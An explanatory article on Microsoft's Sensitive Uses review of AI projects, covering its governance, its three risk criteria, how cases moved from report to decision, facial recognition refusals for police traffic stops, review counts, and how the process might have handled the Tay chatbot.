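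ORA's public policy work creates another conflict of interest, because the office reviews Microsoft's projects and also helps the company argue for what the law should require of them. Its experience with real cases can improve that advice, but Microsoft would benefit from laws that resemble its existing process. When CELA held its Brussels event in early 2020, the European Commission had just proposed a framework that would focus at first on uses of AI that might violate safety or rights, a category very close to Microsoft's own.

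The board of directors could have provided a check on the executives, since 11 of its 13 nominees in 2019 were independent. According to Microsoft's 2017 proxy statement, the board's Regulatory and Public Policy Committee led oversight of corporate social responsibility. But Microsoft's early descriptions of the review do not mention this committee, and in the white paper cases go no higher than the Senior Leadership Team. The overview of trust and governance in the 2019 proxy statement covers human rights, privacy, cybersecurity and sustainability but not responsible AI. Directors may have discussed AI under one of those headings, so the committee could still have had a formal role at the start, but these sources do not establish one.

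### ORA's current position

ORA still runs the review, now as part of the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program. Kluttz describes the Sensitive Uses side as an "internal consulting and oversight function" whose experts work closely with product teams, then write requirements for each system. These two roles can conflict, because the experts who help a team finish its project may also have to stop it.

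According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the office now also defines and periodically updates "restricted uses", which typically carry specific restrictions on development or deployment.

A Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the wider program. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including sales. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) mentions the council as already in place that May.

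The board now also has a stated role. Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with directors through the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. An undated Microsoft article, *Responsible AI*, says that ORA "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". A reporting line would let ORA take a dispute to the board if executives overruled it, while regular meetings might only keep directors informed.

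## How a case was reviewed in the first years

ORA's reviewers relied on employees to report projects, so which projects were reviewed depended on how Microsoft defined a sensitive use and whether an ordinary engineer or salesperson would understand the definition.

### The three criteria

According to Eric Horvitz's website, a proposed product or service is a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of these things:

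- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- having a consequential negative impact on someone's legal position or life opportunities
- restricting or undermining someone's human rights

The second criterion is very broad. Legal position includes a person's rights in a criminal case and whether the law treats them as a minor, a guardian or a citizen. Life opportunities include credit, education, work, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare, and the terms on which people get them. For the third criterion, Horvitz lists nine groups of rights, including privacy, freedom of movement and peaceful assembly.

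Horvitz writes that the Sensitive Uses working group proposed the criteria in 2017 and that the definition has been "remarkably stable" since. Microsoft's early documents only partly support him. The company's white paper *Putting principles into practice* has a narrower criterion in place of the second one, "denial of consequential services", which applied when AI might directly lead to someone being denied a loan, a job, insurance or something similar. A bank that used AI to reject borrowers would meet both versions, but one that used it to charge some borrowers a higher interest rate would meet only Horvitz's, because nobody had been denied a loan. A system that affected people's immigration status would not clearly count as denying a service either, though an employee might still have reported it on human rights grounds.

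The white paper also defines all three criteria by the "use" of AI and leaves out misuse, which is how Tay went wrong. It is broader than Horvitz's version in one respect, since it includes emotional harm and gives almost any scenario involving children or other vulnerable people as an example.

The narrower wording is probably the older one. Horvitz talked about denying people resources and services in his April 2018 lecture, and ITPro described the criterion as a denial of services in 2020. The white paper is undated, but it describes the Responsible AI Champs, a program that began in 2020, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. A Microsoft witness later used a broader wording before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca. The definition on Horvitz's website is very close to the wording in the 2025 report and in Microsoft's *Responsible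 AI Transparency Report 2026*, so it is most likely the current definition rather than the original 2017 text.

| Source | Services, legal position and opportunities | Injury | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, around 2020 | May directly deny someone consequential services or support | Significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm | Significant restriction of freedoms such as expression, assembly or privacy |
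| Canadian testimony | Affects legal opportunities or legal standing | Potential for psychological or physical harm | Any implication for human rights |
| 2025 and 2026 reports | Consequential impact on legal status or life opportunities | Significant physical or psychological injury | Could restrict, infringe or undermine human rights |

The three broad subjects have stayed the same since at least 2018, and Microsoft did not change the examples between 2025 and 2026. But at some point it widened the second criterion considerably and added misuse. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page that was still online in 2026, uses the older wording.

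ITPro's list from 2020 has an extra item, "anything involving the public sector", that appears in none of Microsoft's own versions. Such a rule would have sent every government contract to the reviewers, including the military work that employees were protesting against, so the journalist may have mistaken a common source of cases for a criterion.

### From a report to a decision

In the white paper, Microsoft described how a case moved through the review in ORA's early period:

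1. An employee reported the project through a central submission tool, which sent the report to the local Champ. The employee could be a seller with a customer's request or an engineer working on an internal system.
2. The Champ, ORA and the project team gathered the facts. They followed a guided process to assess the effects on individuals and society, and looked through past cases for guidance on similar situations.
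3. If they found no guidance, or needed more expertise, the Champ presented the case to Aether's Sensitive Uses working group. Its members discussed the case and recommended ways to deal with the risks.
4. The working group could pass a case up to the full Aether Committee, which advised senior leadership directly. Company leaders decided the novel, high-impact cases.

The Champ and ORA then took the advice back to the project team. Microsoft wanted the review to begin early in a system's design, because a compliance check at the end leaves a team with fewer ways to fix a problem.

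Precedent reduced the number of full deliberations. Horvitz writes that reviewers drew on earlier decisions and produced guidance for the company as well as for the team whose project they were reviewing, so one decision could settle later cases. This is efficient and helps to treat similar customers alike, but two projects can look similar on a form and differ in an important detail, such as who is in the database. Microsoft's precedents were internal and the people a system might harm had no part in the process, whereas courts publish their precedents and let the losing side argue that its case is different.

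Reviewers could recommend several things:

- technical changes to the system
- training for staff, or rules about how they use the system
- a narrower scope for the project
- not going ahead at all

Presumably the reviewers could also approve a project as it stood, though Microsoft did not list this outcome. It wrote that teams "have been advised to not proceed" with some projects, which leaves open what would have happened if a team had ignored the advice. A team that did so would probably have needed an executive's backing.

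Reviewers also learned lessons they could apply to other cases. In its January 2021 post, Microsoft wrote that the details of each case had helped it identify who would be harmed if a system failed or somebody misused it, and judge whether the technology was ready for that job. It had also learned to test systems under real conditions, since good results in a lab did not guarantee good results elsewhere.

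### Traffic stops and prisons

The white paper includes one worked example. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft to develop a facial recognition system for three purposes: checking drivers' identities during traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three. The Champ discussed the risks with ORA, the account teams and the customer, and they sent all three to the Aether working group.

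According to Microsoft's training page, the working group decided on each use separately. This let it reject the most dangerous part of the request without losing the whole project.

It refused to support the traffic stops. The group thought neither the technology nor the wider environment was mature enough to limit the damage when the system made a mistake. A false match on the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest. Studies had also found that AI was more likely to misidentify women and minorities, so the police might detain them disproportionately. Microsoft explained this to the customer, who decided not to pursue the idea.

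In Microsoft's account of the traffic stops, the agency asked to check drivers' identities, but the use Microsoft turned down was identifying "persons of interest". A system can check an identity by comparing the driver's face with one license photo, but to find a person of interest it has to compare the face with everyone on a list, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match. If a system wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, it would hardly ever make that mistake with a single license photo, but searching a list of 100,000 suspects would produce an average of one false match for every innocent driver. The agency may have wanted both uses. It isn't clear from Microsoft's account whether the working group would have accepted a simple license check.

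For the two prison uses, the working group agreed to the design and development of a proof of concept, a trial version well short of a full rollout. It required that people keep appropriate control over the system, that Microsoft and the customer be able to exchange feedback, and that the customer train the staff who would use it. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before deploying the system for anything else.

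The difference between the road and the prison makes technical sense. A prison knows who its inmates are and can control the cameras and lighting, so mistakes should be rarer and easier to correct. But the human rights criterion is arguably more relevant inside a prison, because prisoners can't walk away from the camera. The published conditions cover errors and supervision, but not consent or what a prison might do with a perfectly accurate record of where everyone has been.

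### The California police request

Brad Smith had talked about a similar refusal at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. According to VOA News' *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, which carried a Reuters report, a California law enforcement agency had wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The officers wanted to compare the face of everyone they pulled over with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that they would disproportionately hold innocent women and minorities for questioning, because the AI had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

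In Microsoft's January 2021 post, Crampton attributed this refusal to the Sensitive Uses review. She wrote that the company had judged the real-time use of facial recognition on patrol "premature" and drawn a red line for it "as early as 2018". By most accounts ORA did not exist until 2019, so the reviewers in 2018 must have belonged to Aether.

No source identifies this request as the one in the white paper, though the two are similar. Both involved traffic stops and a list of suspects, and Microsoft gave nearly the same reasons for refusing. Smith also mentioned an American prison that Microsoft had agreed to supply, because the environment was limited and the technology would improve safety there. But in the white paper a single agency asks for all three uses, while Reuters reported the California agency and the prison as separate decisions. The white paper also describes ORA and a Champ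 taking part in the case, and neither the office nor the Champs program seems to have existed in 2018.

If there were two cases, it is odd that the second needed a full deliberation, because a red line from 2018 should have been a precedent that let a Champ and ORA settle the traffic stops themselves. The working group may have wanted to look at all three uses together. Or Microsoft may have retold an older Aether case with the job titles of the newer process. The example would then be decent evidence of how the working group reasoned but poor evidence of how ORA's procedure worked.

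Smith also said at Stanford that Microsoft had declined to put facial recognition on cameras covering the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free, because this would have suppressed freedom of assembly. Reuters did not report whether the case went through the Sensitive Uses review. The reasoning differs from the police case because better accuracy would solve much of the problem with traffic stops, but would only make surveillance of the capital more effective.

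Outsiders could not check any of these stories with the customers. A Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers the company had turned down, according to Claims Journal (2019), which carried the same Reuters report.

The 2018 red line covered only one use of facial recognition, and in December of that year Microsoft still had not ruled out sales to the police in general. Only in June 2020 did Smith say that the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the other two companies had already acted. Crampton credits the review with helping Microsoft to see that laws were needed, and it may well have done so, but Microsoft's announcement came a day after Amazon's.

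### Over 200 reviews

From July 2019 to January 2021, Microsoft processed more than 200 reviews, or about 11 a month. The pace rose after March 2020 as its teams and customers looked for ways to use AI against the effects of Covid-19.

That is a small number for a company of Microsoft's size. Perhaps few projects met the criteria. Employees may also have missed some, particularly under the narrower early wording, or kept quiet about deals they wanted to close. Microsoft has not published an estimate of how many sensitive projects went unreported, so it is unclear how much each of these explains the low number.

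The more serious omission is that Microsoft did not say how many of the 200 projects it approved unchanged, approved with conditions or refused. It also did not say how many cases ORA settled by precedent, how many reached the working group or the company's leaders, or how long a review took. The review could have changed most of the projects or hardly any. A refusal rate would be much better evidence than a handful of examples that the company chose itself, although a low rate might mean that reviewers were lenient or that salespeople had learned not to bring in hopeless cases.

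Later reports give the number of submissions but not the outcomes. Microsoft processed over 1,900 submissions between 2019 and June 2026, including more than 450 in the final 12 months, or about 38 a month. Its section on the reviews breaks the recent cases down by technology, customer and industry, but not by outcome. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that the company still said, without giving a total, that it had declined to build and deploy specific applications.

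### Would an employee have reported Tay?

Microsoft has not publicly applied the criteria to Tay, so this is a thought experiment in which the process already existed in March 2016 and someone in the FUSE lab was reading the definition shortly before launch.

Tay did not decide who got a loan or a job, so the first criterion in the white paper would not have applied. Human rights would have been a weak ground for review. Horvitz's list includes dignity and freedom from discrimination, and Tay's tweets attacked people's dignity, but an employee would have needed to predict the tweets to see the connection. Psychological harm is the most plausible ground, because Tay was going to hold unscripted conversations with large numbers of young people on a public network.

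Even so, the employee might reasonably have decided not to report Tay. Under the early wording, the question was whether the *use* of Tay created a significant risk of harm. Tay was meant for entertainment, and XiaoIce had already talked to millions of people in China without a comparable disaster.

The case for reporting Tay is much stronger under the current wording, which covers "foreseeable use or misuse". Someone would still have had to foresee the attack, but a person outside Lee's team who knew how people behave on Twitter might have done better than the team did. After Tay, no developer of a public chatbot could call this sort of abuse unforeseeable.

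Microsoft now reviews chatbots. On the company's podcast, Daniel Kluttz said the most memorable project he had worked on was Bing Chat, Microsoft's first big effort to deploy GPT-4. For Copilot Voice, a spoken version of the company's assistant released in 2024, reviewers arranged for internal and external testers to try to provoke harmful responses, with and without safeguards. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, developers then added protections, including one that blocks the system from imitating a person's voice.

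Similar testing would probably have exposed Tay's "repeat after me" function within minutes. Testers might have had more trouble reproducing the effect of a crowd feeding the bot bad material for hours. If they had found either problem, reviewers would most likely have delayed the launch and set conditions, such as removing the function and supervising what the bot learned.

### What the current program kept

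The Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program still uses the three criteria and relies on teams to report their own projects. Kluttz said on the podcast that his staff sort the reports with help from the Champs and the product team, and decide which projects are in scope.

According to Microsoft, a permanent team in ORA now deliberates on cases instead of the Aether working group. Its members have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science, and a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from elsewhere in the company helps with complex questions. The result is also firmer, at least on paper. The white paper mostly referred to advice and recommendations, whereas the review now ends in requirements that often go beyond the Responsible AI Standard.

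Microsoft has also turned some precedents into general rules. Kluttz said his team first assessed higher-risk services on Azure, the company's cloud platform, one by one and then moved them into a Limited Access program. In that program, Microsoft wants to know who its customers are and what they are doing with the technology. Microsoft's 2025 report to the G7's Hiroshima process separates sensitive uses, which employees must report to ORA, from restricted uses. A third category, "unsupported" uses, covers those that Microsoft did not design or evaluate a system for, or that it recommends customers avoid.

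The projects are now quite different from the early police cases. Generative AI accounted for 77% of cases in 2024. In the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom solutions for customers. The "emerging technologies" half of the program gives engineers guidance on new capabilities before the company has a formal policy on them.

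The conditions Microsoft sets have changed less than the technology it reviews. Smart Impression, a tool for radiologists that Microsoft reviewed, uses a language model to draft the summary at the end of a medical report. As with the prison system, Microsoft required human control and a way to send feedback. The tool is off by default, and a radiologist has to approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. Microsoft tried it first with more than 100 radiologists, who produced 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that some radiologists were no longer checking them closely.
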